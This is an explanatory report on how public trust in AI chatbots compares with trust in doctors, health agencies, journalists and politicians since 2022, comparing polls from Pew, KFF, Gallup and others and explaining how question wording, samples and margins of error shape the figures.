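# How public trust in AI chatbots compared with human experts has changed since 2022

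## What does it mean to trust a chatbot, and how is it measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language by composing its own reply, whereas a search engine points to pages that other people have written. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, in November 2022. Microsoft and Google followed in early 2023 with the products now called Copilot and Gemini, and Anthropic launched Claude that March. In 2024 Google began placing AI summaries, which are short AI-written answers, above the links on its results pages, so many people now read such answers without choosing to use a chatbot. People began asking chatbots questions about symptoms, elections and science that they used to bring to someone with training. "Experts" here means doctors and other health professionals, journalists, and scientists. Search engines are the non-human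 comparison, because people already used them for much of this before 2022.

In this research, "trust" can mean several things. Stated trust is how much people say in surveys that they trust a source. Perceived accuracy is how correct they judge its answers to be, whether or not they act on them. Reliance is acting on advice or changing an answer because of it. Calibrated trust is high where a source is usually right and low where it is usually wrong. An opinion poll alone can't measure calibration, which also requires a record of how often the source errs.

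A man might ask a chatbot late at night whether he can take a cold remedy with his blood pressure tablets, find the answer convincing and take the remedy. If a pollster asked him the next day how much he trusts chatbots on health, he might say "not much". His stated trust would be low, even though his perceived accuracy for that one answer was high and he relied on it completely. Whether his trust is calibrated depends on how often the chatbot gets drug interactions right, and on whether he would have avoided acting on a wrong answer. He isn't necessarily confused, since he might have used the chatbot only because the pharmacy was shut.

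Researchers on automation have long distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) credits this distinction to Lee and See (2004) and reports that participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also relied heavily on AI in their studies, even though they doubted its competence and complained of invented facts and weak mathematics. Social barriers kept them from the human experts they trusted more. Trust and reliance may differ partly because trust is a broad impression of a system while reliance is a case-by-case judgement, as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) puts it. That paper cites experiments in which a task's complexity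 and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI, but not how much they trusted it.

Surveys can measure stated trust and perceived accuracy, but to measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do with advice, usually in an experiment. Some studies instead measure intended reliance, meaning what people say they would do. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), on financial advice, measured intended reliance separately from trust and found that the two were more closely related among participants who knew more about finance. Records of real conversations are only a partial solution. They show what a user typed next but little about the user's private beliefs and later decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

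### Trust in what, and to do what?

It also matters a good deal whether a pollster asks about trust in "AI" or in chatbots. A question about "AI" can bring to mind anything the respondent associates with the word, from job losses to killer robots. *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans used chatbots but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. Someone who doesn't expect AI to benefit society can still believe what a chatbot tells them about a recipe.

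The term "AI tools" is narrower than "AI" but broader than "chatbots". *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) found that among people who had recently used AI for health, 61% had used a conversational system such as ChatGPT and 55% had used AI inside a web search. A question about AI tools therefore also captures opinions of Google's AI summaries.

Questions about AI companies bring in how a firm handles data and makes money. The health research organisation KFF (2026), in its March tracking poll, found that 65% of adults who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool were nonetheless concerned about its privacy. At the other end is the single answer on the screen. In the same poll 92% of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses they had received, yet only 69% said they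 trusted AI tools to give reliable health information. People often think better of the answers they got than of the thing that produced them. (Satisfaction is a soft test, admittedly, and only 19% were "very satisfied".)

People can trust a source to be accurate without trusting it to act in their interest. A salesman may know everything about a mattress and still recommend the one with the best commission. Some researchers include this distinction in their definition of trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and separates perceived competence from shared values as grounds for it. The public seems to care about both competence and motive. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, report that 75% of Americans think it highly important that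 the people who give them health information have medical training, and 73% that they are open about conflicts of interest. Pollsters routinely ask about the motives of human institutions; KFF, for instance, asks whether drug companies and doctors act in the public's best interest. But the best-known questions about chatbots and health concern accuracy or reliability, so a high score on one of them is no evidence that people think the chatbot, or its owner, acts in their interest.

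### One subject, three polls: 18%, a third, or 69%

Three reputable American polls from October 2025 to March 2026 gave very different figures for trust in AI among people who use it for health: 18%, about a third and 69%.

In its *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026), Pew Research Center asked, "how accurate is the health information you get from each of the following?" Among people who get health information from chatbots, 4% answered "extremely accurate" and 13% "very accurate", or 18% combined before rounding. In *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, West Health-Gallup asked how much people "trust or distrust the accuracy" of health information from AI tools or chatbots, with "neither trust nor distrust" in the middle of the scale. KFF asked how far people trust AI tools to provide reliable health information and reported the answers on a scale with no midpoint: "a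 great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all".

| Poll | Respondents | Positive answers | Middle | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Ever get health information from chatbots, even rarely | 18% extremely or very accurate | 58% somewhat accurate | 23% not too or not at all accurate |
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup), October to December 2025 | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | 33% strongly or somewhat trust | 33% neither | 34% distrust |
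| KFF, February to March 2026 | Used AI for physical health in the past year | 69% a great deal or a fair amount | No such option | 31% not too much or not at all |

The surveys differ much more in their positive answers, which range from 18% to 69%, than in their negative ones, which range from 23% to 34%. Pew's headline figure leaves out the 58% who chose "somewhat accurate". Counting them as trusting would raise Pew's result to 76%, a little above KFF's. Whether they should count is debatable, since "somewhat accurate" is a weak endorsement of medical information. But someone with that opinion who took KFF's survey would have had to choose between "a fair amount" and "not too much", and could easily have picked "a fair amount".

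Gallup's neutral option has a similar effect but explains less of the gap. On the generous assumption that every neutral respondent would otherwise have chosen trust, Gallup's figure would have been 66%, within KFF's margin of error. An even split would give about 50%, leaving close to 20 points unexplained. Some people may have chosen "distrust" because Gallup explicitly offered it, and opinions of search summaries may have lowered the figure. Finding out would require putting each question to a random half of the same sample.

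The choice of respondents also affects the results. Pew's group included about 40% of adults, nearly half of whom got health information from chatbots only "rarely". Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of frequent users called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of the rest. So the same question could have given Pew a figure of 18% or 45%, depending on which users it counted. This helps to explain why Pew's figure was lower than KFF's, since KFF's group was smaller (29% of adults) and probably contained fewer people who had barely tried a chatbot. It does not explain Gallup's result, because Gallup interviewed the most recent users and might have expected the most favorable answers.

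The adjective in a survey question also affects the answers. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 47% of users rated the health information from chatbots extremely or very *helpful*, on the same style of five-point scale that produced the 18% for *accurate*. The two surveys were eight months apart and covered slightly different groups, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of the 29-point gap. Even questions with similar meanings can get different answers. In a single KFF survey from June 2024, 36% of adults were at least somewhat confident that health information from chatbots was accurate, while 29% trusted chatbots to provide reliable health information (Presiado, Montero and colleagues, 2024, *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*).

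The three headline figures are all correct, but no single one gives the level of trust. Across the polls, roughly a quarter to a third of users think poorly of what they get from chatbots, and only 4% chose the top answer in each of the Pew and Gallup polls. Many users fall in between, and each questionnaire sorts them differently. Comparing sources within one poll is safer because the wording stays the same. On Pew's question, for example, 65% of those who get health information from doctors and other providers rated it highly accurate.

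### Samples and margins of error

All three polls used probability samples. The pollsters picked people at random, from lists of addresses or by generating phone numbers, so nearly every adult had some chance of selection. Gallup mails paper questionnaires to panel members without regular internet access, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often people who answer online surveys for small rewards. Weighting can make volunteers resemble the population in age or education, but it cannot reliably correct for whatever led them to volunteer. This is a serious weakness for this subject, because people who volunteer for online surveys are probably more likely than average to use chatbots.

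The wording of a question, and not only the sample, can produce an odd result. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports a figure of 62% from an online Harris Poll, while KFF found 32% and Gallup 25%. The Harris question included Siri and Google Assistant as AI tools and covered any past use, whereas KFF asked about the past year. Those two differences could account for much of the gap.

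The margin of error describes how much a poll's result can vary by chance when the sample is random. If pollsters drew a hundred such samples, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure for the population. The margin grows quickly as groups get smaller. KFF's March poll had a margin of 3 points for all 1,343 adults, 6 points for the 407 who had used AI for physical health, and 8 points for the 234 who had used it for mental health. With a margin of 6 points, the 69% means that the true figure is probably between 63% and 75%. The margin doesn't account for the wording of questions, which can change a result much more than chance does, as the three polls show.

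### When does a difference count as a trend?

To show that trust has changed, a pollster has to ask the same population the same question at two dates, using the same survey mode (web, phone or post). Mode matters because some people answer a live interviewer differently from a screen, and because a web-only survey misses people who are rarely online. The difference between the two results also has to be larger than chance would produce. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference is a little over 4.

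KFF has one pair of results that can be compared over time. In June 2024 and again in May 2026, it asked how often people use AI tools or chatbots to find health information, with nearly the same sampling method. The share who do so at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%, according to its June tracking poll (KFF, 2026). This increase in use doesn't show whether people trust these tools more.

Other pairs of survey figures look comparable but come from differently worded questions. News reports compare the 49% of Americans who used chatbots in early 2026 with 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) labels the older figure only a "trend for comparison", because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot and in 2026 whether they *ever use* one. The new wording probably hides some of the growth, since a person who tried ChatGPT once and gave up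 could say yes to the old question and no to the new one.

KFF's 2024 and 2026 figures for trust among users can't be compared directly because they cover different groups. In June 2024, 36% of people who had used or interacted with AI for any purpose, a group that made up 64% of adults, trusted chatbots on health. In early 2026 the figure was 69% among people who had used AI specifically for physical health. Among all adults, 29% trusted chatbots on health in 2024. Health Populi's *Consumers Using AI for Health Especially Motivated When People Lack Access* (2026) reports KFF's 2026 figure for all adults as about a third. That difference is within the margin of error, and KFF had also changed how it recruited most of its sample.

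Even two well-matched polls can show a rise in trust when neither users nor non-users have become more trusting, because the share of users has grown. In KFF's March poll, 69% of users trusted AI on physical health, compared with 18% of non-users. If the share of users grew from 29% to 40% and trust within each group stayed the same, average trust among all adults would rise from 33% to 38%. This composition effect can account for a large part of any apparent rise when a technology spreads as fast as chatbots have.

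Pollsters have asked about trust in doctors and the press for decades, but few survey series about chatbots go back to 2022, mostly because there was little to ask about then. Before ChatGPT's release, pollsters asked about "AI" in general, and for some time afterwards too few people had used a chatbot for health or news to report their answers as a group. Questions also changed as products were renamed (Gemini began as Bard), and the products themselves changed so much that identical questions from 2023 and 2026 would measure opinions of very different systems. KFF's comparison on health use starts in June 2024, nineteen months after ChatGPT's release, and Pew's accuracy ratings come from a single survey in October 2025.

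## How have trust in AI and trust in experts each moved since 2022?

The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in experts can narrow because people trust chatbots more or because they trust experts less. The change in the gap alone doesn't show which happened, so each trend needs to be examined separately.

Changes in trust since 2022 are fairly easy to track for experts, at least for American doctors and health agencies, but hard to track for chatbots. The survey series that go back that far cover "AI" in general, and they measure how people feel about the technology at least as much as whether they believe its answers.

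### AI in general: more worry, and probably less trust

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study funded by the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. In 17 of those countries, including the United States, Britain, China, India, Brazil and Japan, they could compare the answers with those from their own survey in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The two surveys used the same method but different people, so they can show a shift in public opinion but not who changed their mind.

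| Measure, average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 | Countries that moved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% | 13 |
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% | 12 |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% | 15 |
| Think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks | 50% | 41% | 15 |
| Would trust AI more if organisations had safeguards in place | 72% | 80% | 17 |

The percentages make the loss of trust look larger than it was. On the seven-point scale behind the first row, the average answer fell only from 4.8 to 4.6, and willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. Anyone who answers "somewhat agree" or higher counts as seeing AI as trustworthy, so a small drop near the middle of the scale moves many people below that cutoff. Worry rose much more, from 2.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

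Some countries changed far more than the average. Willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. The share of Brazilians who were worried rose from 49% to 75%. In Israel, the share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 68% to 52%. South Korea was the only country where excitement grew, from 57% to 75%.

It is harder to tell what people had stopped trusting. In this survey, "trustworthy" covers safety, security and ethical use as well as accurate and reliable output, so a person who thinks chatbots answer well but their makers are careless with data could give a low score. Each 2024 respondent also answered about one of four uses, chosen at random: generative AI (which includes chatbots), AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. The overall figures therefore mix opinions of chatbots with opinions of other AI, such as software that screens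 job applicants. Respondents in 2024 trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, and in most countries the benefits people expected had hardly changed since 2022. This suggests, but does not establish, that fear of harm grew more than doubts about accuracy.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that as people have used AI more, they have become more aware of what it can and cannot do, and so rely on it more cautiously. If so, the decline in trust would be healthy. But different people answered in each wave, so the comparison can't establish that the heaviest users were the ones who lost trust. In the 2024 data, people who had experienced benefits from AI trusted it more. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that experience makes people more cautious, although trusting people may notice more benefits.

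The polling firm Ipsos has surveyed opinion of AI every year since 2022, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), collects the results. The share of people who say that AI products and services make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, the same 13-point increase as in the Melbourne study. The share who think such products have more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52% to 59%, whereas the Melbourne study recorded a nine-point fall on a similar question.

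Ipsos has changed its list of countries over the years (the 2025 survey had 23,216 respondents in 30 of them), which makes its global averages slightly unreliable. That can't fully explain why the surveys diverge, because they also diverge within single countries. In France, the Ipsos measure of benefits rose by 10 points between 2022 and 2025, while the Melbourne study found that the share of respondents who felt excited about AI fell from 58% to 35%. Wording probably accounts for some of this. "Products and services" may make people think of a translation app or a photo filter, and "drawback" is a milder word than "risk". Ipsos also asks whether people "trust" AI not to discriminate or show bias, and the share who do barely changed, from 56% in 2023 to 54% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

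The evidence that worry has risen is much stronger than the evidence that trust has fallen, which comes mainly from one study that stopped in January 2025. Pew Research Center's (2026) surveys of Americans also show when worry rose. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
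|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the rise in concern happened in less than eight months, between December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and the following summer. Most of the newly concerned seem to have come from the group with mixed feelings, which shrank by ten points, and fewer from the enthusiasts, who were already few. The surveys at both dates were entirely online, so a change in survey mode can't explain the jump. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has grown among both younger and older Americans since 2021.

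The trend has been flat since the summer of 2023, while chatbots have become common. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of American adults who use them rose from 33% in August 2024 to 51% by June 2026, a large increase even allowing for the change in the question's wording. By February 2026, 24% used chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In KFF's repeated question on health, the share of adults who never use AI tools to find health information also fell, from 63% in June 2024 to 41% in May 2026.

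Between August 2024 and June 2026, use rose by about 18 points and concern by one. If concern about AI kept people from asking it questions, or if using it eased their concern, the two trends should have been more closely related. Many of the people in the 51% must also be in the 52%. This is a good reason not to treat the concern series as a measure of trust in a chatbot's answers, even though it is the longest American series on public feeling about AI in this period.

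### Doctors stay near 85%, whatever the trend

The best-known finding on trust in experts comes from KFF's polls of Americans. The share with at least a fair amount of trust in their own doctor's recommendations fell from 93% in June 2023 to 85% in January 2025, according to Advisory Board's *See how American trust in healthcare is falling, in 5 charts* (2025). The second poll had 1,310 respondents, and the eight-point drop is about twice the difference chance would usually produce between two polls of that size.

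The fall doesn't seem to have continued in the first half of 2026. KFF (2026) found that 86% trusted their own doctor or other provider in mid-2026, about the same as in January. But KFF had changed its question from whether people trusted them to make the right recommendations to whether people trusted them to give reliable information, so the 2026 figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

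Other pollsters don't find a fall in the first place. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,904 adults in August 2026 and found 87% confident that their own doctor, nurse or other main provider gives them trustworthy information about public health. It describes that confidence as "both high and stable". The research lobby group Research!America has an upward trend. Its question is about how much confidence people have in doctors to act in their best interest, and in Research!America's *How much confidence do you have in each of the following* the top two answers together come to about 78% in 2022, 87% in 2023 and 88% in 2025. (Two of its other surveys, in 2021 and late 2023, used different answer options and are best left out.)

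These series can't all describe the same underlying movement, but they may conflict less than they appear to. Most of Research!America's rise came between 2022 and 2023, before KFF's series begins. After that, Research!America's figures are level while KFF's fall, but the two questions differ. One is about doctors as a group and their motives, and the other is about a person's own doctor and that doctor's judgement. The 93% reading in June 2023 may also have been unusually high, in which case some of the later fall was a return to normal, but a single starting point isn't enough to tell. By 2025 and 2026, all three pollsters put trust in doctors between 85% and 88%. That level is much better established than the trend, and it shows no sign that doctors are losing the public's trust to AI.

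### What the pandemic took, and what went later

Trust in health agencies, by contrast, has fallen sharply, and much of the decline came before ChatGPT was released. TechTarget reports that in early 2026 KFF's president, Drew Altman, recalled that 85% of Americans had trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, six years earlier, and that fewer than half now trusted it on vaccines. By June 2023, the share who trusted the CDC to make the right health recommendations was already down to 66%.

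BenefitsPRO (2025) reports KFF's figures from June 2023 to January 2025. Over that period, trust in the CDC fell to 61%, in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 65% to 53%, and in state and local public health officials from 64% to 54%. KFF conducted the second poll from 7 to 14 January 2025, after the emergency phase of the pandemic and before Donald Trump returned to office, so neither event easily explains the drop. Lingering resentment from the pandemic may have contributed.

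Trust in the CDC's recommendations then fell more steeply, from around 75% between 2022 and 2025 to 50% in 2026, according to the de Beaumont Foundation's *Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,205 adults that the public health charity ran with researchers at Harvard. Among Democrats it fell from 92% to 34% in a single year, and among independents it fell from 77% to 47%. KFF found lower trust in the earlier years but about the same level in mid-2026, when 51% trusted the CDC for reliable health information and the same share trusted the FDA.

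In its polling dashboard, KFF (2026) traces the first decline in trust in the CDC to Republicans, during the arguments over COVID-19 vaccines, and the second to Democrats, after Trump's re-election and the confirmation of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. Trust fell by about 34 points between 2020 and mid-2026, including 19 by June 2023, though this rough comparison ignores changes in the polls' wording. Politics is enough to explain the timing of both declines. Chatbots may have benefited from them, but it is hard to see how they could have caused them.

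People's doubts about federal health agencies don't seem to have extended to their own clinicians. In Annenberg's data for August 2026, confidence in the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, was between 59% and 61%. Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026) reports that confidence in people's own clinicians was nearly 30 points higher, twice the gap in 2024, and attributes the agencies' decline mainly to fewer people calling themselves "very confident".

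Trust in journalists started much lower than trust in doctors and has fallen further. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, trust in news was 37% in 2026, the lowest since 2015. That is below the 2022 level, so at least some of the decline came after chatbots appeared.

### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on how AI should be developed and governed, runs repeated international online surveys called Global Dialogues that cover chatbots and human institutions in the same questionnaire. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that chatbots rank above elected representatives, civil servants, corporations and faith leaders in trust, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

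This ranking is based on how far participants trusted each party to act in their best interests, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. That is an unusual question to ask about a chatbot, because it concerns motive. Trust in chatbots was about 12 points higher than trust in faith or community leaders, and distrust was 13 points lower. Only about 34% trusted the companies that build chatbots to do what is right, while 55% trusted the chatbots themselves. It is unclear how a chatbot could have the user's interests at heart when its owner doesn't, and some participants may have been rating how helpful or friendly it felt.

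The samples are small for a claim about the whole world. Each round has about a thousand people (986 in March 2025, 1,058 and 1,065 in two rounds that May, and 1,032 in August) from around 70 countries. That is roughly 15 people per country, so the data can support a global average but not conclusions about individual countries such as Kenya or Germany. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the sample "stratified representative". Stratified means that the organisers decide in advance how many people to take from each group, but those people may not have been picked at random.

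Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* says participants also had to complete an online exercise in one of seven languages, on an interface that itself uses AI. People who want nothing to do with AI seem less likely to sign up, and people with poor internet access may never hear of it. Both would bias the results in favour of chatbots. The chatbots' lead over politicians may be large enough to hold despite this bias, but the positions in the middle of the ranking are less reliable.

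The project's most quoted figure is also its least certain. *How the World Lives with AI* gives 58% as the share of people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the same number has also circulated as the share who simply trust chatbots. Calculating the first share requires comparing each person's ratings of chatbots and politicians and counting how many rated chatbots higher, while the second only requires counting the people who trust chatbots.

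The project's other published figures fit the second reading better. The same summary puts the share who trust chatbots at 55%, and the Collective Intelligence Project put it at 50% in an earlier account of a round with about 1,058 people, so 58% would be in the normal range for that question. When asked directly whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, only 38% of participants said yes. Tech and Social Cohesion also reports that "thirty percent more" people trust their chatbot than their representative. If that means 30 points, and 58% trust chatbots, then 28% trust representatives. The share who trust their chatbot but not their representative could then be anywhere from 30% to 58%, and would be 58% only if nobody trusted both.

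The published sentence could still be correct, because people who trust both, or distrust both, can still trust one more than the other. In its blog version of the summary, the Collective Intelligence Project says that people trust chatbots more than representatives, but gives no percentage. That claim is safer, since the ranking holds on either reading.

It is unclear whether chatbots are rising in that ranking. The share of people who think AI would make better decisions than their representatives grew slightly with each of three survey rounds between March and August 2025. With a thousand people per round, an increase that small could be due to chance, and five months is a short time.

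### Which way has the gap moved?

KFF has asked Americans more than once about both AI and human sources of health information, so its data come closest to allowing a direct comparison. The table shows the share of all adults with at least a fair amount of trust in each. The figures for AI are from June 2024 and early 2026, and those for human sources are from January 2025 and mid-2026.

| Source of health information | Earlier reading | 2026 | Lead over AI, earlier | Lead over AI, 2026 |
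|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools or chatbots | 29% | about 33% | | |
| Own doctor | 85% | 86% | 56 points | about 53 points |
| CDC | 61% | 51% | 32 points | about 18 points |
| FDA | 53% | 51% | 24 points | about 18 points |

The gap between trust in doctors and trust in AI has barely changed. It narrowed by three points, which is well within the margin of error, and KFF also changed its wording and recruitment. The CDC's lead over AI shrank by 14 points, or almost half, and about ten of those points come from the fall in trust in the agency. Even if the small rise in trust in AI is due to chance, the CDC's lead would still have dropped to 22 points. The FDA's lead narrowed less over these dates, but only because trust in the agency had already fallen 12 points between June 2023 and January 2025.

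On health, Americans' trust in chatbots has moved closer to their trust in institutions, mainly because trust in institutions fell. It has not moved noticeably closer to their trust in their own doctors. Trust in AI rose only a little, and a composition effect may account for that rise.

Beyond that, the data are limited. For journalists, only one of the two trust measures needed for the comparison has a long series. Outside the United States, the Melbourne study tracks opinion of AI in 17 countries but has no matching trend for doctors or scientists. Its 2024 results hint that the gap varies a great deal between countries. In advanced economies, 78% of people had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest, against 64% for big technology companies. In emerging economies the gap was much smaller,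 at 88% and 84%. These figures cover only one year and measure confidence in who should develop and use AI, not whose answers people believe.

Newer trackers will help to a limited extent. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) compares April 2025 with April 2026 using continuous surveys by the polling firm Morning Consult, with between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month for each brand in each country. Respondents say whether they trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". In the Global Dialogues, companies scored about 20 points below their own chatbots, which suggests that trust in a brand could fall after a scandal at the firm while people still believed what its chatbot told them.

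## Do people trust chatbots or doctors more on health?

Americans and Britons trust doctors far more than chatbots on health. The gap depends on the medical task and, in one British survey, on whether the doctor was at the end of a long shift. But Americans ask chatbots about their health more often than they did two years ago, and their stated reasons are more about speed than trust.

In its October 2025 poll, Pew asked 5,111 American adults the same questions about seven sources of health information. Pasquini and colleagues report that 85% of adults get health information from doctors and other providers at least sometimes, and 22% from chatbots, the lowest share for any of the seven. The table covers five of these sources. Its last four columns show the share of each source's users, including those who use it rarely, who gave it one of the top two ratings ("extremely" or "very").

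| Source | Use at least sometimes | Accurate | Convenient | Easy to understand | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other providers | 85% | 65% | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| People with a similar health issue | 66% | 22% | 28% | 44% | 29% |
| Major health websites | 60% | 48% | 59% | 42% | 10% |
| Social media | 36% | 7% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| Chatbots | 22% | 18% | 48% | 41% | 23% |

People rate chatbots level with doctors on convenience, but on accuracy chatbots trail doctors by 47 points and websites such as WebMD by 30. Although a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, 47% said the information was not too personalised or not personalised at all. A doctor who has examined someone knows things that the person may not think to tell a chatbot.

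Chatbots would probably have scored lower in Pew's survey if everyone had rated them. Nearly all adults get health information from a doctor at some point, so doctors' ratings come from both people who think well of them and people who doubt them. The 59% who never ask chatbots about health did not rate them, and KFF's polling suggests that non-users have a much lower opinion of chatbots than users do.

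Among people without health insurance, 47% called the information they get from health care providers highly accurate, compared with 67% of the insured. Frequent chatbot users rated chatbots about as well as the uninsured rated providers, with 45% calling the information they get from chatbots highly accurate.

Where people go for advice follows a similar order. In Gallup's *Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice*, a web survey of a probability sample in November 2025, 73% said they turn to a doctor or other professional at a practice they regularly visit, 53% to the websites of hospitals, government agencies and other medical authorities, and 16% to AI. But use is only a rough guide to trust, since 16% also turn to social media, which Pew's respondents thought much less accurate than chatbots.

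### What happens when people have to choose?

*Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025) used two 2024 surveys from the Understanding America Study, a probability panel. Both surveys compared AI with human experts directly, whereas people can rate the two separately without deciding which they would believe. In the larger survey, 15.1% of the 10,035 people trusted AI to diagnose a health problem at least as much as a human professional, according to The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds*.

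Only 47.9% of them had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 24.3% had used one, so most were judging a technology they had never tried. The second survey, which 713 of the same people completed, presented AI as a tool in cancer diagnosis, and The ASCO Post reports that the response was more positive. People saw potential in AI that helps to diagnose cancer, though most were reluctant to use AI tools to diagnose their own condition.

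In a British survey, how much people trusted AI compared with doctors depended on the task. The polling firm Focaldata questioned 2,093 adults from an online panel in March 2026 for *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026). Half said whether they would trust an AI system or "a doctor" more to get the right outcome on each of four tasks, or both about the same. The other half compared the AI system with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift".

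| Task | Trust a doctor more | Trust AI more | Trust a tired doctor more | Trust AI more than a tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providing psychological therapy | 78% | 5% | 55% | 12% |
| Deciding who gets emergency treatment first | 65% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| Predicting which patients risk a stroke | 58% | 13% | 45% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 17% | 40% | 24% |

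Doctors lead AI on all four tasks. Their lead is largest on therapy and smallest on skin cancer, where the work is recognising patterns in images. When the doctor was tired, support for doctors fell by 11 to 23 points, but support for AI rose by only five to seven. Many of the people who stopped preferring the doctor said "about the same" or had no view.

On skin cancer, 44% of the British respondents trusted AI as much as or more than a doctor who wasn't tired. The gap between that figure and the 15% in the American survey two years earlier probably doesn't reflect a huge rise in trust, because the British question named a narrow task and offered "about the same" as an answer. The countries and sampling methods differed too. On therapy, the British figure was only 18%.

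King's College London also asked what should happen if an AI system approved by the National Health Service (NHS) disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis. Most respondents (55%) wanted a second doctor to review it, and 26% wanted their own doctor to have the final say. Only 7% chose the option of following the AI if evidence showed it to be more accurate in such cases.

There is less evidence from other countries. In the Global Dialogues, a set of small international surveys, people also trusted family doctors more than chatbots to act in their best interests.

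### More people ask chatbots, fewer want AI in their care

The clearest sign of change is the rise in the share of American adults who use AI for health information at least once a month, which KFF put at 17% in June 2024 and 29% in May 2026. Most of the new users consult a chatbot only now and then. Daily use barely moved, from 6% to 7%, while weekly use rose from 7% to 13%. The share who use AI for health "occasionally", less than once a month, rose from 19% to 31%.

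In another American series covering roughly the same period, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their own health care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health care processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Each poll had about a thousand respondents, so a ten-point drop is roughly twice what chance would usually produce. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the decline to the normal hype cycle of a new technology, in which early excitement gives way to a more realistic view.

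The two series probably differ because they ask about different things. Ohio State asks about AI in the care that people receive, which usually means AI that a doctor or hospital has chosen, while KFF asks about AI that people consult themselves. General disillusionment with AI is a weaker explanation, because it should also have made people less willing to ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

A woman could reasonably be happy to ask ChatGPT about a rash but uneasy if her doctor relied on AI to decide whether it needed a specialist. When she asks ChatGPT herself, she chooses the question, can reword it, and can ignore the answer or show the rash to her doctor. If her doctor relies on AI, she may not know what the AI contributed, and the person she would have asked to check its answer now depends on it.

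In early 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) reported that 60% of Americans would feel uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments, while 39% would feel comfortable. That 39% isn't directly comparable with Ohio State's 52% and 42%, because Ohio State's wording, "part of their care", can include much milder uses. In the 2024 survey, for example, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2024) found that 70% were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment.

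The British data most clearly separate attitudes to chatbots from attitudes to clinical AI, because the same people answered questions about both. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 88% had used a chatbot, compared with 46% of people aged 65 and over. Yet 49% of the younger group opposed using AI to help with clinical decisions in the NHS, compared with 36% of the older group. The younger group had only 222 people, so its exact figures are uncertain, but unfamiliarity with chatbots clearly doesn't explain its wariness.

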